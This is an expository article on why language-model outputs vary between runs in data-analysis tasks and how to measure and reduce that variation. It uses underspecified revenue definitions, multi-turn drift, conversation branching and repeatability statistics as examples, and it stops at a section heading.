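Among the programs that did run, the estimated slopes fell into clusters. Rounding errors or scattered mistakes would be more likely to smear the estimates out, whereas a cluster suggests a group of programs that prepared the data in the same way. The steps where the runs parted support this reading. Agreement with a human analyst's output was lowest for marking reappointments and calculating rates, and higher for fitting the line. (The score for the line probably benefits from rounding, since a line fitted to different rates should differ too.)

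Cui and Alexander name three places where the instructions left room:

- **Sorting.** When records tie on the sorting columns, the software can put either one first, which changes which of them counts as the original appointment.
- **Missing values.** About 1.5% of the records, or 56, name no organisation. A program can drop them or treat "no organisation" as a group of its own.
- **Record selection.** Some programs left out whole files or read the years differently.

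A small number of missing values can have a larger effect on the result. The records cover about 17 organisations a year for twelve years, which gives roughly 200 points for the line. Keeping the records with no organisation name as a group adds up to twelve points, and the fit gives each point the same weight, however few appointments it represents. So 1.5% of the records can become more than 5% of the points. A programmer may drop these records without noticing, because pandas, the most widely used Python library for tables, leaves out rows with a missing group name by default.

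Runs with the same model and prompt still produced different tables at temperature zero, and a few of the estimates would have led a reader to a different conclusion. Near-ties may explain these differences, if the model assigns almost equal probability to two ways of treating missing values. Lower temperatures also did not consistently help the programs finish.

The study used one task and one dataset, and unlike an agent, the models could not run and correct their code. Cui and Alexander identified where the programs diverged and suggest that the prompts were not specific enough, but they did not test whether more specific prompts would have prevented the divergence.

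### One hundred runs of each question

Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, repeated each request more often. They collected 100 questions from statistics courses at the University of Edinburgh and ran 41 of them 100 times each. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for finishing the task, getting the right answer and supplying code that runs elsewhere. They measured instability as the standard deviation of a question's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means the replies split almost evenly between full marks and zero.

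With GPT-4o at temperature 1, instability rose with difficulty in nearly every type of task. For data preparation, the instability score was 0 on easy questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 on medium questions about charts and 1.00 on hard questions about predictive models such as regression. Ni and colleagues compare a single run on these questions to a coin toss. Each score rests on few questions, because the 41 questions are spread over many task types and three levels of difficulty. The scores also reflect more than different readings of a question, because a reply also loses marks if it is unfinished or its code needs editing.

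One of the hard questions asked for the distribution of scores that students had given their teachers, with a comment on whether it was skewed. The usual chart is a histogram, which groups values into ranges, called bins, and draws a bar for each. Of the 100 replies, 87% matched the data to the axes as the markers expected, 76% used the right kind of chart element, and 68% had comments that matched the chart. Some replies added a box plot that nobody had asked for. Others drew histograms with odd gaps between the bars, which happens when the bins are narrower than the steps between possible scores. If scores have one decimal place, for example, a bin from 3.82 to 3.88 will always be empty. The question did not specify the bins, the range of the axis or whether to add a second plot.

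All 100 replies failed the test for the scale of the axes because every chart cut off some of the values. Since every chart had this fault, repeating the request would not have exposed it.

Lowering the temperature did not give all the replies the same form either. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the same question repeatedly at temperature 0.2, its replies fell into two groups by length, which suggests that it had two usual ways of answering.

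Ni and colleagues ran models from 2024 and 2025 between March and June 2025, and they do not claim that newer models are as unstable. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would behave, although the newer models that Cui and Alexander tested also chose differently from run to run.

### Variation that does no harm

When a task is tightly specified, programs can differ in many places and still behave the same way. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked twelve models to write a d-ary heap, a data structure that keeps items in order of priority. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 different programs in each experiment, all of them correct. In ten runs in Rust, for instance, it wrote six distinct programs, and each passed all 28 tests in the prompt. They differed in variable names, layout and comments.

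Unlike monthly revenue, a heap has a textbook definition, so the prompt did not have to specify what the program should do. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with the New Brunswick study, which tested the same model among others, but a single programming task is not enough to establish that.

Differences in the text also do not show how good the programs are. Mistral Medium gave 50 different programs in 50 runs in both Python and Rust. In Python, every program passed the tests the model had written for itself. In Rust, only 31 of the 50 compiled, so the other 19 could not run. The text varied for both Opus and Mistral, and only running the programs showed which variation was harmless.

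Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found similar stability in a different task. They asked GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and ran the task three times. In each run, about 96% of the 258 test cases were valid. For 33 of the requirements, the number of valid cases was the same in all three runs, though the cases themselves could differ.

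### Agreement that hides an open choice

In the same study, one requirement stated that a professor cannot teach colleagues. The intended meaning was professors who teach a course together, but in all three runs GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, as many of the university's students had. Someone who compared the three runs might therefore have concluded that the requirement was clear.

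Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens. They took deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of programming exercises with known solutions, and sampled ten programs for each from three models at temperature 0.8. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test input. One exercise was to return the maximum value from a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number.

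Vaguer wording increased disagreement by a factor of 2.79 on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the vague versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. All ten were wrong in the same way on 23% to 55% of these exercises, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, compared with 10% to 16% for the original wording. Professional requests may be vague in other ways than these rewritten exercises, but the result shows that agreement between runs does not prove that a request was complete.

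If ten runs all give the analyst 920 for March, the model is very likely to choose one particular definition, but the company may use another. Comparing runs is a good way to find choices that vary, but someone has to check the definition to find the ones the model makes the same way every time.

### Writing the choices down

The direct remedy is to state the choices in the request. The analyst could ask for "revenue by calendar month in Sydney time, orders minus refunds, with each refund counted in the month of the original order". Writing this request also brings up a choice that the table of four totals ignored, since a refund paid in April for a March order could reasonably count in either month.

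Bertran and colleagues tried this on the question of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They gave the agents one human team's documented method and let them depart from it for good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original figure. However, the dataset and its published results are famous enough to be in the models' training data, which may have pulled the estimates in the same direction.

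*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can reproduce published figures from a written method. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex received different amounts of information and tried to reproduce 72 figures on immigration and support for social policy. The researchers counted a figure as an exact match only if three reported numbers or markers all agreed.

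| Information supplied | Exact match, Claude Code | Exact match, Codex | Same sign and significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of methods | Below 1% | 1.1% | 69% and 78% |
| Statistical model and published results | Below 1% | 39.4% | Above 91% for both |
| The above and the original code | 100% | 100% | Not a separate question |

From prose alone, the agents reached the same conclusion most of the time, but they reproduced the exact numbers reliably only when they had the program. When Codex was given the statistical model and results, two of its five runs matched at least 95.8% of the numbers, while others matched almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that some runs happened to calculate and round the way the original software did.

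They traced much of the remaining variation to four decisions about the data that the article and its supplement never mentioned. One was how to treat the code 999,996, which meant "no answer" in a column of household incomes. The others concerned self-employment, education categories and the choice of a reference country. Different runs made these decisions differently, and the number of survey respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000. The original description presumably seemed complete to the people who wrote it. People who write a specification for a model also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

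Conclusions need a written rule too, because runs with similar estimates can report different conclusions. When the same two agents chose their own methods for the immigration question, Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in two of twenty runs. Both were among the nine runs whose plans had no explicit rule for what would count as support. When a new prompt told the agent to pick results that favoured the hypothesis, 18 of the 20 runs reported support, although the estimates had hardly changed.

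The model can also ask the user about anything unclear. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model to play the user. The system wrote several programs for each task and asked a question whenever they behaved differently. On ambiguous exercises, the share of correct solutions rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% achieved with the original wording. On 23% of the exercises the system asked nothing, because the model had misread the task the same way in every program. Questions work best where the model's runs disagree, so they do not replace a definition from someone who knows what the figure is for.

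### Schemas, chart templates and tests

Other remedies apply to the output. An output schema specifies the form a result must take, such as a table with one row per month and columns for the month and for revenue as a number. It prevents one run from returning "Mar" and another "2026-03", or one from adding a column that breaks the next program. It doesn't define what counts as revenue, so all four March totals would pass. In the New Brunswick study, almost all the tables that the programs produced had the right columns, data types and ranges of values, yet the figures in them differed.

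Schemas can help more in work with many steps. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite an experiment by Dhage on agents in regulated tasks. Checking the agents' final output and restricting their tools each had mixed effects on repeatability. In most set-ups, the remaining variation disappeared only when the system also checked the agent's plan against a schema before the agent called any tool. This is probably because a plan in a fixed form has to state some choices that would otherwise be implicit in the generated steps.

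A chart template fixes the look of a chart in the same way. It is stored chart code that already sets the chart type, colours, title and axis units, so the model supplies only the table of numbers. With a template, the analyst's bars could not have changed to a line or a paler blue. The numbers can still vary, and the template can suit new data badly, for example if refunds push one month below zero on an axis that starts at zero.

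A looser version gives the model rules for choosing the chart. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) includes such a prompt for a set of chart requests. The model must use any chart type the user names. If the user asks about a trend, it may choose a bar or line chart, and for a distribution it may choose among four types. These rules exclude a heat map of monthly revenue, but they would still have allowed the analyst's bars to become a line.

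Tests check a program's behaviour, whatever its text looks like. Mandl and colleagues describe the principle with a function, π, that keeps only the properties of a result that matter for the next step. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). For the analyst, π could keep the twelve totals, the chart type and the axis unit, and ignore variable names and the sentence introducing the chart. These properties and the conditions for accepting a result are set before the run and stay fixed while the model works. More than one result can meet the conditions.

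In the March example, a test sample with no refunds and no orders near midnight would give the same total under all four definitions, so every program would pass. A better sample has an order of 100 in mid-March with a refund of 10, and an order of 50 at the end of March that falls in April by Sydney time. The four programs then return 150, 140, 100 and 90, and only the last matches the company's definition. Because the amounts differ, a wrong total also shows which choice caused it. But if the refund in the sample was paid in March, the test would still accept a program that puts April refunds for March orders in the wrong month.

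## What users lose when they revise a result or go back to an earlier one

A precise request and a good test settle what the first result should contain, but people rarely stop there. An analyst might ask for the axis in thousands, then ask for the old chart back, and next month ask for the same report with new records. Each of these requests depends on keeping something that already exists, but a language model can only generate new text.

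### Changing one detail

When the analyst asks for thousands, the model receives the conversation so far, including the program for the first chart, and writes a whole new program. Nothing prevents it from changing lines the request doesn't affect. It usually reproduces them, because the old program is in its input and copying it is the most likely continuation. But it copies one token at a time, and any token can differ from the original.

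Suppose the program is 400 tokens long, ten of them have to change, and the model copies each of the other 390 correctly with probability 0.999. It copies all 390 correctly with probability 0.999³⁹⁰, or about 0.68, so nearly one revision in three changes something the analyst did not mention. Many of these changes will be harmless, but where the model is almost equally likely to write "bar" or "line", a change produces a different type of chart.

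Rewording a prompt can change the reply even when the meaning stays the same. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared exact repeats of a prompt with versions that used synonyms or light rephrasing. A third condition included the previous answer in the next prompt, which is closer to a real conversation. The prompts were short everyday requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden, and each ran 20 or 30 times on two small models.

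The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so 1 means every run produced a different text. Word overlap is the number of words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs.

| Model and prompt | Distinct answers, T = 0 | Word overlap, T = 0 | Distinct answers, T = 0.7 | Word overlap, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, exact repeat | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
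| GPT-4o mini, reworded | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini, previous answer included | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exact repeat | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reworded | 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, previous answer included | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

At temperature zero, rewording more than doubled the number of distinct answers. At 0.7, almost every answer was already different, so rewording made little difference to that number. Including the previous answer in the request at 0.7 kept the new one noticeably closer to it, though hardly any two replies were identical. That fits the analyst's second chart, which resembled the first but differed by more than the one change requested.

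The study counts words and does not measure whether the meaning changed. Nicholson also reports running Llama one request at a time with fixed seeds, so even the few differences between Llama's outputs on exact repeats are surprising. Comparing the rows is therefore more useful than looking at any single value.

*Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of eight heavy users of chat models, five software developers and three interface researchers. Six were frustrated that they could only accept a reply as it stood or have the model regenerate all of it. One had asked for a change to a single paragraph and got a different essay. Another worked around this by writing long prompts that listed the paragraphs to leave alone.

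Seven of the eight people edited the output by hand instead of requesting a revision. One said that when a result was "90% right" they were "scared to ask for changes" in case the good part got worse. No one else put it that strongly, and a sample of eight people selected for heavy use is not enough to establish how common the worry is. Editing by hand makes sense, though, because changing one line leaves the others exactly as they were.

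### Details supplied one message at a time

People constantly spread their requirements over several messages, as they do when revising a chart. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects the results. The study split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task that included writing code, database queries and captions for tables. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

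Average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces over a conversation. The spread between runs is more relevant here, and Laban and colleagues measured it for each instruction as the difference between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. This difference more than doubled in the conversations, to about 50 points on average, while the best runs scored only 16% lower. The same facts could therefore lead to a good answer in one conversation and a failure in the next.

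Setting the temperature to zero reduced the gap much less in conversations than in single requests. With GPT-4o, the gap fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 when a single request gave complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations. A gap of about 30 points remained even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero.

The models tended to offer a full solution before they had all the details, filling the gaps with assumptions. Their later replies relied on these early attempts even when the attempts were wrong. If the user leaves a choice open and the model makes it in its first reply, that choice becomes part of the input to the second, so a small early difference can affect the rest of the conversation.

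*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2026 follow-up, argues that the loss comes from a gap between what users express and what the models understand, not from a lack of capability, and that larger models will not close this gap. It proposes a second model, the mediator, that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions before the main model reads them. It reports a significant improvement, but on benchmarks whose simulated users all behave in much the same way.

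Both explanations are reasons to put the requirements together in one place. When Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces as one bulleted list, the models averaged 95% of their performance with the original instruction. Repeating the pieces at the end of an existing conversation helped less than starting a new one with the list. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with the pieces spread over a conversation, 76.6 when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9 when the list opened a new conversation.

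The comparison used older models and simulated users, but it suggests that after a few corrections, it is better to start a new chat with one complete request than to add another correction. The analyst should also paste in the current program, because otherwise the new chat will write a different one.

### Getting an earlier version back

Asking for the first chart again failed partly because the conversation had grown. Sending the original request in a new conversation avoids that problem, but the model still generates the chart again, so the result may differ from the first.

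The chance of getting a version back by rerunning the request depends on how common that version was. In the earlier example of March revenue, the total of 920 came up in 56% of runs and 950 in 6%. An analyst who got 950 and wants that program back would need about 17 attempts on average (1 / 0.06), and would have to recognise it when it appeared. This may happen often, because someone who generates five charts and keeps the most striking one may well have picked an unusual one.

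One of the eight developers Amin and colleagues questioned had received a "perfect function" about twenty messages earlier and could not find it again. This developer sometimes had the model rewrite it, and complained only that this was wasteful. But the new function might also behave differently from the lost one. Six of the eight kept copies of good output in separate documents, using programs such as Notion, Word or Google Docs. Copying by hand is tedious, but the saved copies don't change when the model runs again.

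In the study by Gu and colleagues, the old results still existed but were hard to find. The ten participants worked at a data analytics software company and had used ChatGPT to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers. Their sessions averaged 29.5 exchanges and 16.3 distinct charts. When they returned, all ten first had to work out again what the conversation contained. Four looked for a particular item, such as a chart of coffee spending that the participant had zoomed in on. Having to search through about sixteen charts, several of which may be drafts of each other, could understandably lead people to ask again instead.

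The researchers themselves had to recover the charts because shared ChatGPT conversations did not include them. Their software reran the saved code in an environment modelled on OpenAI's, using a list of libraries they got by asking ChatGPT. This recreated the charts without asking the model to write anything new, although a different version of a library could still have changed how a chart looked.

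### Recomputing a document

Users sometimes get a new result without asking for one. A spreadsheet recalculates a formula whenever its inputs change, and users rely on this because an ordinary formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Excel's COPILOT function, which Microsoft announced in August 2025 according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026), let users call a language model from a cell.

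A formula such as =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) sent the instruction and 99 customer reviews to a model in one request, and the model could return a whole column of labels. Correcting a spelling mistake in one review changed the model's input, which could change the labels of the other reviews. A chart that counted the positive reviews would then change as well, but the edit history would record only the corrected spelling.

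Microsoft warned in the function's documentation that results could differ on recalculation, and could change over time even with the same arguments because the company intended to update the model. It told users to use ordinary formulas for anything that needed accuracy or reproducibility, and to avoid the function for financial reporting. Users could keep the results fixed by copying them and pasting them back as plain values, but this removes the prompt and the link to the data. The label then stays the same even if the review is rewritten, and the user needs to record the prompt somewhere else.

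The function never left preview. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced that the function would be removed on 14 September and directed users to the Copilot chat pane beside the sheet. The notice says the change will streamline Copilot in Excel and does not mention unstable results. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) objected that a chat pane is no substitute, because a formula updates when its inputs change, while someone has to read a chat answer and paste it in. For repeatable work, pasting is an advantage because the answer stays the same until someone replaces it.

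Office Watch also noted that Microsoft had not said whether existing workbook formulas would keep returning results. It advised readers to assume they would break and to convert them to values before the deadline. A document that calls a hosted model whenever it recalculates can therefore lose its contents if the provider ends the service.

### Chains of steps

The analyst's monthly report is made in steps that build on one another: cleaning the records, totaling them, drawing the chart, and so on to the covering summary. If each of ten steps has a 0.9 probability of giving the same result when rerun on the same input, the probability that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

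| Chance that one step repeats | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

This holds even if the steps are not independent, because the chance for each step is the chance that it repeats when every earlier step has repeated. The figures are strict because they count a chain as failed once any step differs. Two chains can differ in the middle and still reach the same result, as Khatchadourian's agents often did.

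Only the steps that call a model lower the chance that the whole chain repeats. If eight of the ten steps are fixed code and two call a model, the chain repeats with probability 0.9², or 0.81. Saving the output of a finished step has the same effect as turning it into fixed code. If an analyst saves the results of the first nine steps and reruns the tenth, only the tenth can change.

A chain of model calls can vary between runs, and it can also damage the work passed from one step to the next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each editing task was paired with its reverse. In one task, the model split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with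 the original document. The researchers chained ten such pairs, 20 edits in all, and compared the final document with the original, using a program for each field that ignored harmless differences such as 0.2 kg for 200 g.

After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini kept 96.8% after the first pair of edits and 81% at the end, more than the roughly 72% it would have kept if every later pair had done the same proportional damage. Most pairs did little harm, but a few lowered the share of content kept by ten points or more. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss, and GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs.

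A user who finds the first few revisions clean learns little about the next one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. Longer documents also fared worse. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000.

The analyst's program is probably safer than these averages suggest, because 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss. Models are also improving fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, kept 15% of the content, while GPT-5.4 kept 72%, and the study predates the strongest current models. The study measured damage over one chain of edits, so we can't tell from it how much two runs of the same chain would differ.

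### Branches and checkpoints

Much of this trouble arises because the chat window puts every attempt into one growing conversation. A branch instead copies the conversation up to a chosen message and continues separately. The analyst could ask for the chart in thousands in one branch and leave the original chart and its program unchanged in the other. Nothing the model writes in the first branch becomes part of the input to the second.

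Seven of the eight heavy users studied by Amin and colleagues had already improvised ways to branch their conversations. One kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open at a time, and another typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark a change of direction. The researchers then built CanvasConvo, which lets a user start a branch from any message and shows the conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a map. They gave it to 24 people for five days.

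The participants created 79 branches in 165 conversations. Nearly all of them (96%) found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation, and 87% found it easy to recover earlier prompts or results. However, the study had no comparison group, and an introductory task had encouraged everyone to create branches, so the counts probably overstate how often people would branch unprompted. Most activity took place in the ordinary chat, and one participant kept to it out of habit and never used the map.

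One participant "didn't know what the branch knows", meaning which earlier messages it had inherited. This matters for repeatability because a user who is wrong about what a branch contains cannot tell whether two branches started from the same input. An interface could prevent this confusion by showing which messages each branch inherited.

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) describe a system that stores the exact list of messages under a fingerprint computed from their content. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the same messages, character for character, and the user can start new branches from there. Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari call this deterministic, which is true of the saved messages, but the model still has to generate a reply to the next question, and that reply can vary.

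The checkpoint also contains only messages, so if a later step in the analyst's session had overwritten the sales table, going back to the earlier conversation would not bring the old table back. Running the restored program would then draw the chart from the new data.

Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari tested whether branches improve answers, using 30 invented programming conversations. Each conversation described a problem, moved through three unrelated topics, and returned to the original problem with a final question. Before answering, the model processed about 31 messages without branches and 13 with them. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the answers, giving 8.67 out of 10 with branches and 8.46 without. The gain came almost entirely from better focus and better use of the earlier discussion, and accuracy hardly changed. With branches, 20 conversations scored higher, nine scored the same and one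 scored lower.

That gain is small, and it comes from scenarios built to favour branching, with no human users. Laban, Schnabel and Neville offer some independent support, because they found that GPT-5.4 preserved 78% of the content without irrelevant documents in its input and 72% with them. The stronger reason to use branches is that they keep the earlier version available, however good or bad the next reply is.

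### Comparing versions and editing a selected part

Keeping two versions is of limited use if users can't see how they differ. In Amin and colleagues' first study, one heavy user compared alternatives by placing two browser tabs side by side. CanvasConvo put the branches on one map, and some participants compared outputs by switching between them. Others still found it hard to combine what they had learned from separate branches, and one asked for a way to merge two ideas. The ratings from the five days cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much a side-by-side view alone would help.

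A comparison tool lists the lines that differ between two programs. It would have shown the analyst at once that the chart type and title had changed along with the axis. Comparing the twelve totals as well would have revealed a change in the December figure, even one caused by new data rather than new code.

Limiting an edit to a selected passage goes further, because it prevents changes elsewhere. The user selects the passage, the model writes a replacement, and the software inserts it and leaves the rest of the text as it was. In the earlier example, the 390 tokens that should not change would all stay the same, whereas a full rewrite preserved them all only 68% of the time. A prompt that asks the model to keep everything else the same does not guarantee this, because the model still has to write the rest out again.

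CanvasConvo has a toolbar of this kind, which shortens, rephrases or summarises the selected text and shows a preview before the user accepts the change. One of the heavy users had asked how anyone would know that such a tool changed only the selected text, and showing the differences before applying them is a good answer.

Giving a model the means to make small edits does not ensure that it will use them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which the models could have used to make targeted replacements. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 completed 49% of its tasks by writing files out itself and 45% by running code. The researchers did not tune the tools, and a dedicated editing program might do better. Still, a limit on what may change is more dependable when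 the software imposes it.

A narrow edit leaves the code outside the selection unchanged, but it can still change how that code behaves. To show revenue in thousands, the model could change the format of the axis labels, which affects nothing else, or divide the revenue column by 1,000 in the selected line. With the division, the bars would look right, but a later, unedited line that writes the monthly totals to a file would export figures a thousand times too small. The analyst should therefore run the whole program again after a narrow edit and compare the totals with the previous ones.

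## Measuring how repeatable a task is

Published rates of variation depend on the task, the wording and the model, so they are a poor guide to any particular job. The analyst can measure how much the revenue report varies by sending the same request many times and comparing the results. This requires little beyond the model calls, but a few easy mistakes can make a task look more repeatable than it is.

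### A procedure

1. Choose the level of sameness that matters and write down the test for it before the first run.
2. List everything that stays fixed: the full request, the model snapshot, the settings, the data and the software that runs the generated code.
3. Choose the number of runs in advance, based on the deviation rate that would be acceptable.
4. Run each request in a new conversation, with any response cache switched off, and spread the runs over several days.
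5. Compare the results using the test from step 1, and keep every output in case a different test is needed later.
6. Report the number of runs, the number that deviated and the number that failed to finish.

A response cache would make the task look perfectly repeatable, because every later run would return the first run's stored reply. A prompt cache can stay on if it is on in normal use, since the model still generates a new reply each time.

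The list in step 2 should describe the requests that the software actually sent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which agents tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The models came from four providers and were all meant to run at temperature 0.3, but a later audit found that the requests to Anthropic left the temperature out, so Claude ran at its default of 1.0. This made every comparison of Claude's variability with that of the other models unfair.

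### Five measures for one request

Suppose the analyst asks for March revenue ten times and gets 920 six times, 1,000 twice, and 870 and 950 once each. Suppose also that the right answer is 920. In the table, n is the number of runs, d is the number of distinct results, c_j is the number of runs that gave result j, x_i is the total from run i, x̄ is the mean total, and p is the chance that a run gives the right answer.

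| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct results | d / n | 0.40 |
| Match rate between pairs of runs | Σ c_j(c_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | 0.36 |
| Share of runs giving the most common answer | max c_j / n | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the total | √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)) | 39.8 |
| Chance that k runs all succeed, for k = 3 | p^k | about 0.2 |

The share of distinct results tends to fall with more runs, because later runs repeat earlier results. In the Feynman test the share was only 0.08, yet two runs picked at random rarely matched. The pairwise match rate does not tend to fall with more runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but these are not independent tests, because each run appears in nine of them.

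Counting distinct texts also treats harmless differences the same as important ones. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), three models each wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six cases at temperature zero. All 120 of GPT-4.1's replies were different, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 distinct texts and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. But for the clinical cases, 83.8% of GPT-4.1's plans and 96.2% of Sonnet's prescribed low-intensity aerobic exercise.

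Some studies of prose use a similarity score instead, which can miss changes in meaning. "Revenue rose by 6%" and "revenue fell by 6%" may score as close matches because they share most of their words. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.932 out of 1 when the same question was repeated and 0.962 when it was reworded. It is hard to see why rewording would make answers more alike, and neither score shows which facts changed.

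The standard deviation suits estimates that scatter around one value, but not the March totals, which come from different definitions of revenue. Their mean is 934, which no run returned, so it is more useful to list each total with its count.

The last measure, p^k, needs a small correction when p comes from few runs. With 6 of 10 runs correct and k = 3, the simple estimate is 0.6³, or 0.216. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. The corrected estimate is the probability that k different runs, drawn at random from the n runs, are all correct. With c correct runs, this is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here it is 20 / 120, or 0.167.

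### One success in five attempts

Reports on coding models and agents often give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, usually written pass^k, is p^k.

| Chance that one run succeeds | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
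| 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.95 |

Pass@k can make a task that fails half the time look almost as dependable as one that fails one time in a hundred. It is a fair measure when a reliable test can pick out the successful attempt, as when a programmer runs five candidate fixes against a full set of tests. The analyst has no such test for the December total and usually looks at only one run.

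Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between attempts at fixing 500 real software faults from a public benchmark. They ran each agent ten times on every fault, for 60,000 runs. One agent fixed 34.4% of the faults on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it fixed 52.9% of the faults at least once and 15.5% all five times.

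These figures also show why the calculation has to be done for each task before averaging. If every fault had the same 34.4% chance of being fixed, the agent would fix 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and only 0.5% on all five. In fact it fixed some faults nearly every time and others almost never, a difference that is lost if p is averaged first and then raised to the fifth power.

### How many runs

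Ten matching runs out of ten rule out only deviation rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each run independently deviates from the expected result with probability r, the chance that all n runs match is (1 − r)^n. With r at 26%, ten runs would all match about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is 0.049. In general, the upper bound on r after n matching runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n for larger n.

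| Matching runs, no deviations | Upper bound on the deviation rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 3 in the approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, which is 2.996. Ruling out rarer deviations takes many more runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a minimum of more than 2,995 clean trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion for one in a billion. At 90% confidence, about 45 clean runs are enough to bring the bound down to 5%, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), compared with 59 at 95% confidence.

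The formula applies only when no run deviates. If one of ten runs deviates, the exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives an upper limit of 39%. With one deviation, it takes 473 runs instead of 299 to reach the 1% bound. Some published thresholds look lenient by this measure. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, call a model 99% consistent on a question if it gives the same answer in nine of ten runs. A model that deviated in a quarter of its runs would meet that threshold on nearly one question in four.

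If a person will check the draft, ten or twenty runs are enough to expose a serious problem. A report that nobody checks needs a few hundred runs, or a process that reuses the same program each month instead of having the model write it again.

Repeating one task many times does not show how other tasks would behave. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average success rate, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be, was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. More runs would improve the estimate for those 20 tasks but would not remove the uncertainty from having only 20.

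### When runs are not independent

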